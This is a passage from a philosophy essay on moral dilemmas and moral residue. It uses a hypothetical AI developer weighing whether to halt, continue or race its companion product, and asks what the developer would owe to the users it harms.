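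Large companies can make this kind of guilt easy to avoid. Walzer describes the practice of loading some of a firing squad's rifles with blanks, so that no soldier knows whether he fired a fatal shot. He thinks this is a kindness to soldiers who believe the execution is right. But if a soldier believes the prisoner is innocent and the blanks still comfort him, his belief can't be very serious. The engineer who shuts down Karl's companion may never hear of Karl, and the executive who ordered the shutdown may never see it happen, so each can feel that someone else did it.

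### Dilemmas of one's own making

Omar wasn't to blame for the school's new closing time. But suppose he had known all along that the two journeys would clash, and made both promises to please everybody. Aquinas and Donagan denied that an innocent person could be left with only wrong options, but they allowed that someone who had already done wrong might be. Donagan didn't think this revealed a deep flaw in a moral theory, since it is hardly surprising if things go badly when people don't follow the theory.

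One of Aquinas's examples suggests that people in this position sometimes have a way out. A man who would do his duty only to win admiration does wrong whether he does it for that reason or neglects it, but he can avoid both wrongs by giving up that motive. Similarly, a developer that encouraged Karl to drop his friends might be able to undo some of the damage before halting, perhaps by changing the companion to encourage him to see them again. The developer couldn't do this if it had to choose immediately between HALT, CONTINUE and RACE.

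Thomas Hill rejects even dilemmas that people create through their own wrongdoing. He says that human beings are imperfect and often guilty, but morality always calls on them to decide conscientiously and act rightly from now on. If earlier wrongdoing could remove every right option, a moral theory would give wrongdoers the least guidance, though they need it most. McConnell points out that this dispute is mainly among philosophers who deny that any other dilemmas exist. Those who believe in dilemmas have less reason to care how a particular one arose.

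Hammerton can agree with Hill without excusing Omar, because he would say that Omar, like Sylvia, did wrong by making conflicting promises. He also gives the example of someone who programs a drone to kill a person and then releases it. The programmer plausibly does wrong when he releases the drone, not days later when it finds the victim.

A person who makes clashing promises may not know at first whom he has wronged. Hammerton says he finds out when it becomes clear which promise he ought to break. If Omar ought to break his promise to his neighbour, she can then blame him for making promises so carelessly, even though he is right to leave her waiting now.

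This is more convincing about the drone than about Omar or the developer. Once the drone is in the air, its owner has nothing left to decide. The developer still has to decide whether to shut down Karl's companion, and it would be odd to tell Karl that the developer wronged him only while designing the product. But if the developer did wrong again by shutting the companion down, Hill's question about what it should have done instead has no good answer. Perhaps the best description is that the developer wronged Karl when it made him dependent, and that shutting the companion down infringes his right but is justified. Karl then has a complaint about both acts, although only the first was wrong.

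### Is the developer in a dilemma?

The choice between HALT and CONTINUE is like Sylvia's. It is not symmetrical, because CONTINUE harms 100 people and HALT harms 20, and it is not incomparable, because both do the same kind of harm. A moderate deontologist who thinks that numbers count can therefore say that the duty not to harm the 100 overrides the duty not to harm the 20. If HALT also harmed 100 people, the developer's position would be much more like Sophie's.

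An absolutist can't say this if the constraint against doing serious harm applies to both groups. She has to either accept a dilemma or follow Donagan and find a condition in the constraint that permits the smaller harm, perhaps that people who can't avoid doing harm may do the least harm they can. This condition would remove the dilemma, but it would also make her absolute constraint look very much like Hammerton's minimising rule.

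RACE is a better candidate for incomparability, because a sure injury and a tiny chance of killing everyone are such different things. Still, we can compare them in extreme cases. Suppose there were no rival and RACE had a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing all 8 billion people. That is 0.008 expected deaths, and few people would think it worth injuring 20 people instead of 10 to avoid that risk. If the chance were one in ten, almost nobody would think the developer should race.

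Somewhere between those chances, it becomes unclear which option is worse. There may be a fact about this that nobody knows, in which case the developer isn't in a dilemma. Or there may be no such fact, in which case the developer is in a dilemma only if both duties stay in force when neither outweighs the other.

A real company's problem is probably mostly ignorance. It won't know exactly how dangerous its system is, what its rival will do, or how many of its users are like Karl. Better evidence can't remove a genuine dilemma, but it can reduce ignorance, so a board that calls its choice tragic before testing the system or speaking to its users is giving up too early.

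The developer may also have partly caused the conflict. If it designed its companion characters to be hard to leave, it helped create the situation in which halting harms people like Karl. If it made its rival hurry, it helped create the danger it now wants to prevent by racing. Aquinas and Donagan could then accept that the developer has no innocent option. But if Karl's dependence was nobody's fault, and the rival would have raced anyway, their exception doesn't apply.

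It makes sense to ask these questions about a company because it has a board that can decide for it. The developer and its rival share no such board. If each had a duty to its own users and they couldn't both fulfil those duties, people who deny that moral dilemmas exist could still say that each company had a right option. Their arguments apply most clearly to someone who can choose what to do, and nobody can choose what the two companies do together.

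### What would the developer owe?

Even if the developer isn't in a dilemma, it may owe something to the people it harms. If halting infringes Karl's rights but is justified, the developer should apologise to Karl, pay for his treatment and lost earnings, and help him manage without the companion. He can claim these things even if halting was the best choice, just as the cabin's owner can bill the backpacker who survived the storm by using the cabin.

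The developer owes Ines less, because her panic attacks began before she used the service and halting the service only ends its help. Simon Blackburn describes a coach who rightly picks Agnes for a team instead of Belinda. The coach hasn't wronged Belinda, but he should still talk to her, encourage her and suggest how she could improve. This is basic decency, and the developer could similarly help Ines find another service. If the developer gave her less notice than she was owed, it would also owe her compensation.

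If the developer races and is justified, it will owe more to the 10 people it injures. Feinberg retells a case of Thomson's in which an attacker drives at someone in a tank with a child tied to the front. The target can save himself only by blowing up the tank, which would kill both the attacker and the child. If he does, he owes the attacker no compensation, but he has a strong obligation to set things straight somehow with the child's parents. The 10 are as innocent as the child, and the developer couldn't answer their claims by pointing out that racing had made billions of people safer.

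Being willing to pay for harm doesn't make it permissible. A hiker who breaks into the cabin on a sunny day because he wants lunch still acts wrongly, even if he leaves cash on the table. Similarly, a developer can't justify CONTINUE by setting up a fund for the 100 when it could have halted and harmed 20. The developer has to provide whatever it owes the 8 billion people it puts at risk before any catastrophe, through precautions and an honest account of the danger.

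The developer shouldn't be the only judge of what it owes. The sociologist Max Weber admired leaders who do terrible things for good reasons and suffer for them inwardly. Walzer distrusts such a leader because he decides his own punishment. Walzer thinks that someone who commits a definite crime should receive a definite penalty, after which his hands are about as clean as human hands can be. A company that decides in private how sorry to be and how much to pay also sets its own penalty. A court or an independent panel could set it instead, after hearing from Karl.
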